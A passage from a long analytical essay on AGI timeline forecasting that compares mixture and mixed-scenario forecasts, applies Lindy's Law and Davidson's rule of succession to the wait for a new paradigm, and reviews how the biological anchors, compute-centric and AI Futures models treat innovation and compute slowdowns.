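Some forecasters average dates instead of probabilities. They find the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each world, average the two dates, and do the same for every other percentage. In this example, the result is a uniform distribution from 2036.5 to 2048.5. It has the same mean as the mixture, but about 71 percent of its probability falls before 2045, in years when AGI has no chance of arriving in either world.

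*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods for epidemic forecasts. It recommends averaging probabilities when each forecast describes a different possible future, and averaging dates (or other predicted values) when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution. Pure scaling and pure shift are rival accounts of how AI works, so the gap between their forecasts is informative, and a forecaster should keep it by averaging probabilities. If two people agree that AGI needs one more discovery but differ slightly on how long it will take, their forecasts are closer to noisy estimates of the same distribution.

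Averaging probabilities also makes the combined forecast too spread out if the individual forecasts are well calibrated but differ from each other. If the individual forecasts are overconfident, the extra spread can improve the result. Nobody can check which case applies to AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

Real mixed forecasts rarely have such an obvious gap in the middle. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* expects ordinary progress in deep learning to produce a bump in probability within about two decades, but sees no bump for a major scientific breakthrough, because it "could've happened yesterday". If a breakthrough could come in any year, its probability fills the gap. A smooth curve centred on the late 2030s may therefore come from someone who believes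 in a mixed scenario or someone who can't decide between two extremes.

### A true mixed scenario

Now suppose that AGI needs both enough compute and one missing discovery. The compute will exist at the start of 2030. The discovery arrives at random from the start of 2027, with a mean wait of eight years, and then takes two years to scale up. These numbers are also illustrative. Forecasters can get an arrival rate in several ways. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses nine years as its central estimate for an advance as large as the transformer, because the transformer is nine years old.

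AGI then arrives at

T = max(2030, T_D + 2),

which places a sequence inside a joint requirement. A discovery that arrives at random with a mean wait of eight years has happened within x years with probability 1 − e^(−x/8). The chance of AGI by time t is therefore zero before 2030 and

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t − 2029)/8)

from 2030 onwards, because two years of scale-up after the start of 2027 gives 2029.

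The chance of AGI by the start of 2030 is about 12 percent, since the discovery would have to come during 2027. The median is 2029 + 8·ln 2, or about 2034.5, and the 90th percentile is 2029 + 8·ln 10, or about 2047. AGI has a 55 percent chance of arriving between 2032 and 2045, the years that the mixture of pure scaling and pure shift rules out.

In this scenario, the median depends more on the discovery than on the compute. Delaying the compute by five years, to 2035, moves the median by only about six months, because by then the discovery is the more likely cause of any delay. Halving the mean wait for the discovery moves the median almost three years earlier, to 2031.8.

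If researchers have not made the discovery by the start of 2032, the expected wait is still eight years and the median moves to about 2039.5. Each further year without a discovery delays the median by another year, so there is no sudden jump like the one in the mixture. This assumes the forecaster knows the arrival rate. If she doesn't, a long wait is also evidence that the rate is low, and her median should move later by more than a year for each year of waiting.

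A mixed scenario can be one part of a mixture forecast. If a forecaster gives 30 percent to the pure-scaling world above, 50 percent to this mixed scenario and 20 percent to the pure-shift world, her median is about 2033 and her 90th percentile about 2057. Forecasters also mix methods of estimation. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author weights three ways of estimating when AI will be able to automate coding, and the model combines them into one forecast. The model's latest version also accounts for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect, which is a small scale-up lag.

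### What a planner loses with only a median

The mixed scenario and the equal-weight mixture of pure scaling and pure shift have different implications for planning, even though 2034.5 is a median of both. In the mixture, AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 and a 50 percent chance of arriving after 2045, so every date in between is a median. In the mixed scenario, those chances are 31 and 14 percent. A safety programme that will be ready in 2032 is therefore much more likely to be too late in the mixture than in the mixed scenario, and a research field that needs 20 years to mature is much more likely to be useful.

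In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the general case against single dates. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year but gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculates that this implies a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. An official who planned only for the next term, the most likely of these periods, would probably be wrong.

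Single dates also make it easy to misjudge how much a forecast has changed. In early 2026, several newspapers reported how far Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had pushed back its predictions since *AI 2027*. The group objected that the newspapers had compared its old most likely year with newer figures based on medians, which would have been later even if nobody had changed their mind.

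A median date also doesn't show what causes the delay. In Sandberg's main run, computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of futures and neuroscience in 35 percent. With older data on computing power, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51 percent against 32. Sandberg argues that people would get much more warning if computing power arrived last, because they would see working emulations of small animal brains long before a human one was affordable. If neuroscience arrived last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of no apparent progress, and there might be enough computing power by then to run very large numbers of emulations at once.

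The same reasoning applies to AGI in a mixed scenario. If the discovery comes early and developers have to wait for compute, governments can watch the method improve as it is scaled up. If it comes in 2045, developers may already have far more compute than AGI requires, and the two years spent scaling up the method could provide most of the warning.

Planning for one date can also distort how a community spends its money, even if the date is well chosen. *Views on when AGI comes* describes funders who all accept the same correct forecast and each pay for the few projects that look most valuable under it. Together they overspend on quick projects and spend nothing on a project that would help in 30 years but not in ten. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to study the models behind competing forecasts and test their plans against each one, instead of averaging the dates.

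### When compute and discovery depend on each other

The worked example assumes that the discovery's timing is independent of compute growth. But faster compute growth could easily coincide with an earlier discovery, since an investment boom pays for both data centres and researchers, and more compute allows larger experiments. Slower compute growth could also coincide with an earlier discovery. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts are likely to arise when researchers reach the limits of the current paradigm. If so, disappointing results from scaling might discourage investment in compute while pushing researchers to look for alternatives sooner.

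The direction matters a lot for early dates. Suppose enough compute is equally likely to become available in 2030 or 2036, the mean wait for the discovery is equally likely to be four or 12 years, and the scale-up still takes two years.

| Relation between compute and discovery | Chance of AGI by the start of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Early compute goes with a fast discovery | 39 percent | 2036 |
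| Independent | 29 percent | 2036 |
| Early compute goes with a slow discovery | 20 percent | 2036 |

The median is the same in all three cases, but the chance of AGI by 2035 is almost twice as high in the first case as in the last. The effect reverses when either route alone is enough for AGI. A tendency for the routes to succeed or fail together then makes early AGI less likely, because if one route fails, the other is less likely to succeed.

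Forecasters disagree about how strongly compute drives discovery. *Views on when AGI comes* quotes Carl Shulman's argument that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high now because developers are moving so quickly through the range of compute that AGI might need. A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's *A bear case* similarly concludes that, to the extent scaling drives transformative advances, they are more likely before about 2030 than after. On this view, a constant arrival rate is wrong even as an approximation, because the rate should fall when compute growth slows.

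*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* replies that Shulman's argument works only if every necessary input is growing as fast as compute. The number of people doing original work on the nature of intelligence has grown much more slowly, many new researchers work on variations of the same ideas, and hiring more of them barely speeds up insights that must come one after another. A forecaster who accepts Shulman's argument should let the arrival rate of discoveries rise and fall with the growth of compute. One who accepts the reply can keep that rate nearly constant, but should expect AGI to need more than one discovery.

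## How long does a new paradigm take to arrive and be scaled up?

The worked example of a mixed scenario assumed, for illustration, that the missing discovery would take eight years on average to arrive and that developers would need two more to scale it up. Forecasters have little evidence for estimating either number apart from the dates of past discoveries, and different ways of reading those dates give median waits ranging from a few years to several decades.

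### Alexander's argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to people who say that language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. He grants the first two claims for the sake of argument but disputes that the third follows from them.

He begins by asking how new the paradigm would have to be. He lists landmarks on the way to today's models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with extra layers between input and output) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then asks which of these advances AGI will share with language models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use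 deep learning. Prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say that the field went wrong at the transformer. The missing advance may therefore be about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning.

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the same rule he applies to the survival of trends. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

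P(t) = t/(a + t),

where a is the number of years since the last one. To see why, let u be the fraction of the gap that has already passed. The next advance is more than t years away only if u is below a/(a + t), and since u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of that is a/(a + t). Solving for the time at which the chance reaches q gives t = a·q/(1 − q). The median wait is therefore a, and the 25th percentile is a/3.

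| Size of the missing advance | Years since the last one | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander stresses the 25 percent column. He argues that even someone who is sure AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer or deep learning should see a one in four chance of AGI within three to five years, about when people who expect language models to suffice predict it will arrive. The medians are 2035 and 2042, so although the essay argues against complacency, its central estimate is a medium timeline.

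He says one can't find the 25th percentile by halving the median because the rule has a heavy tail. The tail affects the high percentiles much more. If discoveries came at a constant rate with the same nine-year median, the 25th percentile would be 3.7 years instead of three, but the 90th would be 30 years instead of 81.

Alexander expects little further delay after the discovery. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. He also claims that if language models stopped improving, laboratories would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress would then continue from where it stopped, at the same rate. If so, a forecaster could extrapolate from language models even if language models never reach AGI.

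### Davidson's generalised rule of succession

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy uses closely related mathematics and gets much lower probabilities. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort and compute the field is using and that AGI hasn't arrived.

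He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2), so after 64 failures by 2020 it is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

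Davidson thinks this is too high because Laplace's rule would have given AI research a 50 percent chance of succeeding in its first year. His replacement has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success before any failures;
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower that chance;
- the year in which the trials begin;
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year or a given percentage increase in research effort or compute.

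With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of success within t more trials after n failures is

P = t/(X + n + t − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson's central value is X = 300, which gives 16/379, or 4 percent, by 2036. Alexander's formula is the case X = 1. Taken literally, it implies that in 2017 a second advance as large as the transformer was certain to follow within a year. If that chance is set at one in ten instead (X = 10), the formula becomes t/(18 + t). The median wait is then 18 years and the 25th percentile is six, both twice as long as Alexander's.

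The definition of a trial also matters. Davidson expected research effort and compute to grow quickly, so defining trials by either one gives many more of them before 2036.

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with trials starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1 percent | 4 percent | 9 percent | 12 percent |
| Researcher-years | 2 percent | 8 percent | 15 percent | 25 percent |
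| Compute | 2 percent | 15 percent | 22 percent | 28 percent |

Davidson combined these approaches and gave an initial 10 percent weight to AGI being impossible. He estimated the chance of AGI at about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and at 20 percent by 2100. In a review of forecasting models, Epoch AI placed the median arrival date under his approach after 2100, compared with 2052 for a model based on the compute needed to match the brain.

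Davidson's numbers are lower mainly because he forecasts AGI as a whole, using only the fact that it hasn't arrived yet, while Alexander assumes that everything except one advance is already in place. Davidson presents his result as a prior to update with other evidence, and a forecaster in 2026 has a great deal of other evidence. His framework is more useful here as a check on Alexander's rule, because it shows how optimistic that rule is soon after a discovery.

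### Which past advances count?

Alexander's rule uses only the date of the latest comparable advance, so its estimate depends heavily on which advances a forecaster considers comparable. If AGI needs an advance only as large as the step to reasoning models, which came two years ago, the median wait is two years. If it needs one as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron, which came 59 years ago, the median wait is 59 years.

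Using more of the list makes the estimate depend less on one date. The multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer arrived within the 70 years after 1956, or about one every 23 years. If that rate is constant, the median wait for the next is 16 years and the 25th percentile is nearly seven. The list has three entries from the 16 years since 2010 (the transformer, training on human feedback and reasoning models), or about one every five years. But two of those three are evolutions of the current paradigm, so the faster rate applies only if the missing ingredient may also be an evolution.

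The list also contains only successes on the path to today's language models, because Alexander compiled it by looking back from them. A similar list for a field that stalled would look very different. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and the transformer came only seven years after that, so a forecaster can't infer much from these two gaps about the length of the next one.

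### When AGI needs several discoveries

Some models estimate how many insights are missing rather than how long the next one will take. The forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes one such model, built by a research group. It assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that improve capability without using more resources. The group listed the major insights in the history of AI, and the user guesses what share of all the necessary insights people have already had.

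The answer depends largely on the guess about what share of the discoveries has already been made. If researchers have made a share p of them in h years and continue at the same rate, the rest will take h·(1 − p)/p years. With a start in 1956, that means eight more years if 90 percent are done, 17.5 if 80 percent are, and 47 if 60 percent are. A modeller must also decide which part of the record to project forward, because the group's list goes back to China's Han dynasty and discoveries have plainly not come at a steady pace since then.

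Another drawback of counting insights separately from compute is that an insight's value can depend on compute. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so it would have looked like a smaller insight in 2017 than in 2023.

Suppose, for illustration, that discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of one every five years, roughly the pace of Alexander's list since 2010, and that each depends on the one before. The chance of making at least k of them within t years is

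P = 1 − Σ e^(−t/5)·(t/5)^i / i!,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1.

| Discoveries needed | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 63 percent | 86 percent |
| 2 | 8.4 years | 26 percent | 59 percent |
| 3 | 13.4 years | 8 percent | 32 percent |

If discoveries come one after another from the start of 2027, with a mean wait of five years each, and the last takes two years to scale up, the median date for AGI is about mid-2032 with one discovery, 2037 with two and 2042 with three. At this rate, a forecaster with a medium timeline must think that AGI needs at least two more discoveries or that something else will delay it. If two research groups could work on two discoveries at the same time, the median wait for both would fall from 8.4 years to 6.1.

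These figures assume that every discovery is useful for AGI. The sceptics think the transformer was a very large advance in the wrong direction, and that the next large advance could be another. If only half of discoveries are useful, the median wait for a useful one doubles to 6.9 years.

Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several achievements, either in sequence or in any order. These models lowered the probability of AGI in the first decades of research but hardly changed the result for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many of the achievements were complete by 2020. The rows of the table differ in how many achievements are still missing, a number nobody knows.

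### Harder ideas and more researchers

Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, which could make the next paradigm harder to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace for a scientific field, so he treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait.

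Applying Lindy's Law to research effort instead of calendar time gives a rough idea of what this implies. If effort has grown by 20 percent a year since 2017 and continues to do so, the field will match the total effort of the past nine years in only 3.2 more, which becomes the median wait. If the next advance takes twice that much effort, the median is 5.3 years. For the median to return to nine years, the next advance would have to take about five times as much. Advances could therefore keep arriving at a constant interval even if ideas were becoming harder to find very quickly, and Alexander gives no data on how quickly this is happening in AI.

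*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues that original work on intelligence has grown much more slowly than the field. If so, growth in total headcount may also be the wrong measure. Davidson's researcher-year figures count everyone, and using them doubles his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. A narrower definition of a relevant researcher could well raise it less.

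### Would progress resume where it stopped?

Alexander's claim that laboratories would need only a few months to replace a stalled paradigm is hard to reconcile with his nine-year median. If the right proposal already exists, laboratories only need to test it and scale it up, but otherwise the stall will last until someone finds it. Suppose language models stalled today and a forecaster thought there was a 40 percent chance that the right proposal already existed. Using Lindy's Law for the remaining 60 percent, she should give an overall 45 percent chance that the stall lasts more than three years.

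Alexander also says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, most of the effort of the past nine years went elsewhere, and the lack of a successor is weak evidence of how hard it is to find one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thinks the companies are already working hard on every available approach, but agrees that they won't put their full effort into finding a new paradigm until scaling stops working. On that view, the search would still expand if scaling stalled, but from a higher level of effort than Alexander suggests.

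Another reader suggests a commercial reason why a company might leave a promising method unused. A developer that replaces its best model every couple of months gains little from a model that learns on the job, since each customer's copy would have to start learning again after every upgrade. Such learning would be much more attractive to companies if progress from scaling slowed. This supports Alexander's view for methods that mostly need engineering, but it isn't a reason to think an undiscovered method would be found just as quickly.

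Even if a new paradigm arrives quickly, progress may not return to its old trend. Suppose language models are on track to reach AGI in 2031, but progress stalls from 2028 to 2031. If it then resumes where it stopped and at its old rate, AGI arrives in 2034. If developers keep building data centres during the stall and the new method can use all the extra compute, capability may jump back to the old trend, and AGI may arrive soon after 2031. If investors lose interest and construction stops, AGI could arrive much later than 2034. The rate of progress could also differ under the new paradigm. The transformer, for example, gained more from each increase in compute than the networks it replaced.

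### From an obscure idea to AGI

The most detailed argument about the time from idea to AGI began in October 2025 with *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), which put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1 percent. Bouchard defines AGI as a system that matches humans in data efficiency, reliability, adaptability and creativity, and thinks that language models can't become one. Bouchard expects a better paradigm to come eventually, but considers it "extremely unlikely" that it would get from conception to a working AGI in seven years, even if someone discovered it soon.

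Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who also doubts that language models will reach AGI, replied that language models themselves developed quickly. In 2018, he argues, the paradigm consisted of little more than a paper or two, and by 2025 it had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and produced systems that pass PhD qualifying exams in every field. He thinks people in 2018 would have called a prediction of this absurd. Byrnes concludes that the time from obscurity to AGI could be long or short. He adds that a new paradigm could now advance faster, because researchers have far more compute, better software and more experts in running large computations.

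Bouchard answered that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. People with short timelines expected them to need another two to seven, so by their own account the whole process would take nine to 14 years. This is a fair objection to citing language models as an example of a seven-year path to AGI. But it gives little support to "extremely unlikely", because a method that came so far in seven years might have reached AGI in that time if it had started with today's resources.

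Byrnes asked why anyone should put the chance of a seven-year path below, say, 10 percent, and suggested starting nearer to 50 percent. Bouchard cited slower precedents, such as the 41 years between backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. Bouchard also cited LeCun, who in 2024 expected his own research programme to take at least a decade and probably much more.

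Byrnes and Bouchard turned out to be timing different periods. Byrnes agrees that a research programme takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to AGI. His claim is about the time from its last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. The right programme may already be decades old, and he guesses that AGI might arrive only zero to two years after the first obviously impressive results. He also said he wouldn't have objected if Bouchard had written "below 20 percent". Bouchard had never given a number for this step and described the estimate as an intuition.

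In a model with a separate discovery date and scale-up lag, the length of the lag depends on what counts as the discovery. If it is the first paper, the discovery may already have happened, but the lag is long. Dating the discovery to when the method first shows its strength makes the lag short, but much of the development then comes before the discovery. A forecaster who takes her arrival rate from dates of first papers and her lag from Byrnes's zero to two years will leave out the years between the first paper and the first strong results, and her forecast will be too early.

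Existing data centres remove only some of those years. A laboratory with a large cluster can start a big training run without building anything, but someone still has to recognise that the method deserves one. Suppose a researcher first tests the method with a millionth of the compute of a leading model, and a laboratory then increases the compute a hundredfold at a time, taking six months to run and study each test. Reaching full scale would take 18 months even if the chips were already available.

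How much the hardware helps also depends on the method. The commenter titotal objected to Byrnes that much of today's infrastructure is optimised for the current paradigm and that a different one would have its own bottlenecks. Byrnes replied that some tools would carry over and others wouldn't, and that people already use JAX, a programming library for machine learning, for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose software but doubted that tools built for deep learning would help much with ideas outside it. A descendant of Mamba could run on existing chips almost immediately, while a method that learns continuously from its own experience might need new training software and data sources.

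The compute requirement is uncertain too. Bouchard cites a common estimate that the human brain performs about one exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of each of the top three supercomputers at the time. A large company can afford that, but most researchers with an untested idea cannot. Byrnes thinks the brain needs much less compute than today's language models. If AGI does too, a small group could develop a new method into AGI without large data centres, and the lag could be very short even if the big laboratories ignored the method.

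### Do AI research agents bring discoveries forward?

Alexander expects the supply of research effort to grow even faster once AI systems contribute to it. The effect could be very large if they speed up discovery itself. Suppose the rate starts at one discovery every five years, as before, but doubles every two years. The median wait then falls from 3.5 years to 2.3 for one discovery, from 8.4 to 3.9 for two, and from 13.4 to 5.0 for three. Needing three discoveries rather than one would add less than three years to the forecast instead of almost ten.

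The evidence from 2026 that AI speeds up research is stronger than the evidence that it speeds up discovery. In November 2026, Globaia reported a METR estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That estimate covers progress as a whole, most of which may come from faster engineering within the current paradigm. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* models the speed-up from AI coding help as growing roughly exponentially while full automation of coding is still far off. It also assumes that AI systems will eventually do all important coding tasks at least as well as humans. This is a judgement about the future, and it leaves open whether the same systems could choose a promising research direction.

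Bouchard cites an earlier METR study in which programmers with an AI assistant were 19 percent less productive. That result predates the 2026 models, so it is weak evidence of what they can do. But the change from that result to the doubling a year or so later shows how quickly a forecast based on such measurements can go out of date.

Faster coding has a limited effect if coding isn't the main bottleneck. If researchers spend half the time between discoveries writing and running code and the other half working out what to try, making coding ten times faster raises the rate of discovery only 1.8-fold. Even instantaneous coding would only double it. To get the repeated doublings in the example above, AI systems would also have to take over much of the thinking, and the compute for experiments would have to keep pace.

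Current systems can't do this, according to the strong form of scepticism that Sarma and colleagues describe. The abstraction barrier would be one reason, since a system unable to form fundamentally new concepts might never come up with a different theory of learning. A reader in the Astral Codex Ten discussion similarly thinks that language models are systematically bad at "hyperpolation", which means extending a pattern into a new dimension instead of continuing it along a familiar one, and that scaling won't fix this. Another reader replies that humans find hyperpolation hard too, so this weakness alone wouldn't show that the current paradigm is insufficient.

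The objection has less force if the missing method already exists in some neglected paper. An AI system with no original ideas could reimplement hundreds of old proposals, test them at increasing scales and report which improve fastest. This would shorten the period between a programme's first paper and its first impressive result, which on Byrnes's account takes up most of the time. If nobody has had the necessary idea yet, the wait depends mainly on human researchers.

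Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of this work AI has taken over. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most important leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, and they say planners should revise long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of it. They think the leading laboratories can measure this much better than anyone who has to infer it from indirect signals. Even an accurate percentage would be an incomplete guide to when a new paradigm will arrive, because AI could automate half of all research tasks without automating the few that produce one.

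## How do quantitative timeline models treat innovation and a slowdown in compute?

Three of the best-known AI timeline models are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020), Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) and the AI Futures Model (December 2025). All three treat research as making AI more efficient at a fairly steady rate, and count each gain as extra compute, rather than giving the discovery of a new paradigm its own date. Their dates therefore depend heavily on how long compute can keep growing. By late 2026, AI already took up about half of the world's most advanced chip production, which limits how much more AI compute can grow by taking production from other uses.

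### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, which is a different target from AGI. For a system built like existing neural networks, she used the formula

training compute = F × H × K·P^α.

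F is the number of operations the system performs per second at human speed. H is its effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it needs to get one useful piece of feedback. K·P^α is how many pieces of feedback its training requires, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants based on existing networks. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and P on about 3 × 10^14.

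Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, which is how long a system must wait for feedback as it learns. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research project may have to wait months. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and the compute required varies more than ten-million-fold across that range. Her median estimates ran from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

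She then divided her probability among six hypotheses about which estimate is right, and kept some for the possibility that all the estimates are too low.

| Hypothesis | What training would require | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime | 5 percent |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20 percent |
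| Genome | A similar system whose data needs depend on the size of the human genome | 10 percent |
| Medium or long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network with feedback after hours to years | 45 percent |
| Evolution | The compute of all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations | 10 percent |
| None of these | More than the evolution estimate | 10 percent |

The last step is to estimate when a developer could afford the required compute. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that Cotra forecast hardware prices, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic efficiency. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount of compute a developer can buy, and better algorithms lower the amount required. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer can afford the required compute by then.

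This model usually represents a missing ability as a need for more training compute. Cotra noted in 2020 that AI systems had not clearly shown that they could learn new skills quickly, but thought they might just be too small. If this ability requires training on long episodes, the horizon rises from seconds to months and the compute required rises in proportion. Only the last row of the table covers the possibility that the methods of 2020 would not work at any of these scales. That could happen if the standard training procedure kept getting stuck on mediocre solutions, or if the brain were far more powerful than she assumed.

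Cotra could see someone defending 25 percent for that row, but not 50. She argued that evolution is a wasteful way to produce intelligence and that engineers could improve on it with smaller populations and cleaner tests of the behaviour they want. This is a reasonable argument that AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, but 10^41 operations is so far out of reach that the argument does little to narrow down when AI will arrive. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method and agrees that it has most of the weaknesses critics have pointed out.

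### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) adds feedback from AI to AI research. It defines AGI as one or more AI systems that can readily do virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in physical jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

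The main inputs are the effective compute needed to train AGI, the gap between that amount and the amount needed to automate 20 percent of tasks, the growth of investment, and the returns to research. The simulation then repeats a cycle:

1. Developers spend more on chips and train a larger system.
2. The system's effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do.
3. AI takes over that share of the work in hardware and software research, if there are enough chips to run it.
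4. The research makes chips and algorithms more efficient, with each further gain harder to find than the last.

AGI arrives when the share reaches 100 percent. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is a public version with inputs that users can change.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes a framework in which capabilities "increase continuously" with training compute and work on algorithms. In this framework, AI that can do 80 percent of tasks will do the rest once effective compute has grown enough. A forecaster who believes the last tasks need a new method has to express this by raising the compute requirement for AGI.

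She could also try widening the gap between 20 and 100 percent, but this can make AGI arrive earlier instead of later. If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20 percent and starts helping with research sooner. To represent a late obstacle, she would have to raise the requirement as well.

Partial automation could still help researchers find a missing method. If AI did 95 percent of research work, the same researchers could do up to 20 times as much by concentrating on the remaining 5 percent. This assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions and that developers have enough compute for the extra experiments.

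### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its forecasts on a trend in AI capabilities rather than on comparisons with the brain. It starts from METR's time horizons for coding tasks, measured at an 80 percent success rate, and estimates how they grow with effective compute. The user chooses the time horizon at which AI would become an "automated coder", a system that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff.

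The model estimates when that happens by projecting the leading project's compute and workforce, which both grow more slowly in later years, and adding the effect of AI coding help on research. After the automated coder, the main variable is "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this too, it can do AI research without people. The milestone closest to AGI is AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The model runs many simulations with different inputs to produce a probability distribution for each milestone.

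The model could represent a missing method as a longer required horizon. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. These are only about ten doublings apart, so the longer requirement would delay the milestone by 3.4 years if the horizon doubles every four months, or by six years if it doubles every seven. But if AI can't learn on the job and no amount of scaling would fix that, the model may give a date that is much too early even with a very long required horizon.

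The user can also make the horizon grow more slowly. By default, each doubling takes less effective compute than the last, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, switching to ordinary exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster trend since 2024, it arrives in 2030. Neither setting makes progress stall until someone makes a discovery. Kokotajlo has raised the idea of giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope, which would be much closer to a mixed scenario.

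The small scale-up lag in the 2026 version delays the use of a new method but doesn't determine when someone invents it. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from AI research ability to general ability as very rough, and a missing skill that matters little for AI research could still delay AGI.

### What the AI Futures authors add by hand

The authors adjust the model's output to make their own forecasts. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. The model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, but he thinks data could slow progress more than this implies. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

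The late end of his distribution thus moved by 23 years and the median by less than two. We would expect this from someone who thinks the model is probably sound but may have missed something important. Suppose a forecaster gives the model an 80 percent chance of being right and assigns the other 20 percent to a scenario where a missing discovery delays everything by decades. Her overall median is then the model's 62.5th percentile, because 50 percent is 62.5 percent of 80 percent. Her 90th percentile falls in the scenario with the delay, so it depends almost entirely on when the discovery arrives.

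Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6 percent chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. He considers continual learning and learning from small amounts of data especially plausible candidates for what AI still lacks. He thinks both could reach human level within a few years, and that AI might automate AI research without either. For example, a developer could give AI agents large file systems as memory, update their parameters regularly, and pool what all the deployed agents learn. He expects the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon after research speeds up.

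This argument works only if AI can do AI research without the missing abilities. Choosing a research direction requires learning from slow feedback and building up judgement over years, so an AI that learns poorly from experience would probably do it badly. If so, AI might automate coding on schedule but contribute little to discovering a new paradigm.

Lifland adds years for programming errors, data shortages and missing paradigms together, so readers can't tell how much of the delay he attributes to each. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups scrutinise influential compute-centric models as closely as climate and economic models are scrutinised. Those groups could usefully separate missing discoveries from ordinary modelling error.

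### A discovery as a discount on compute

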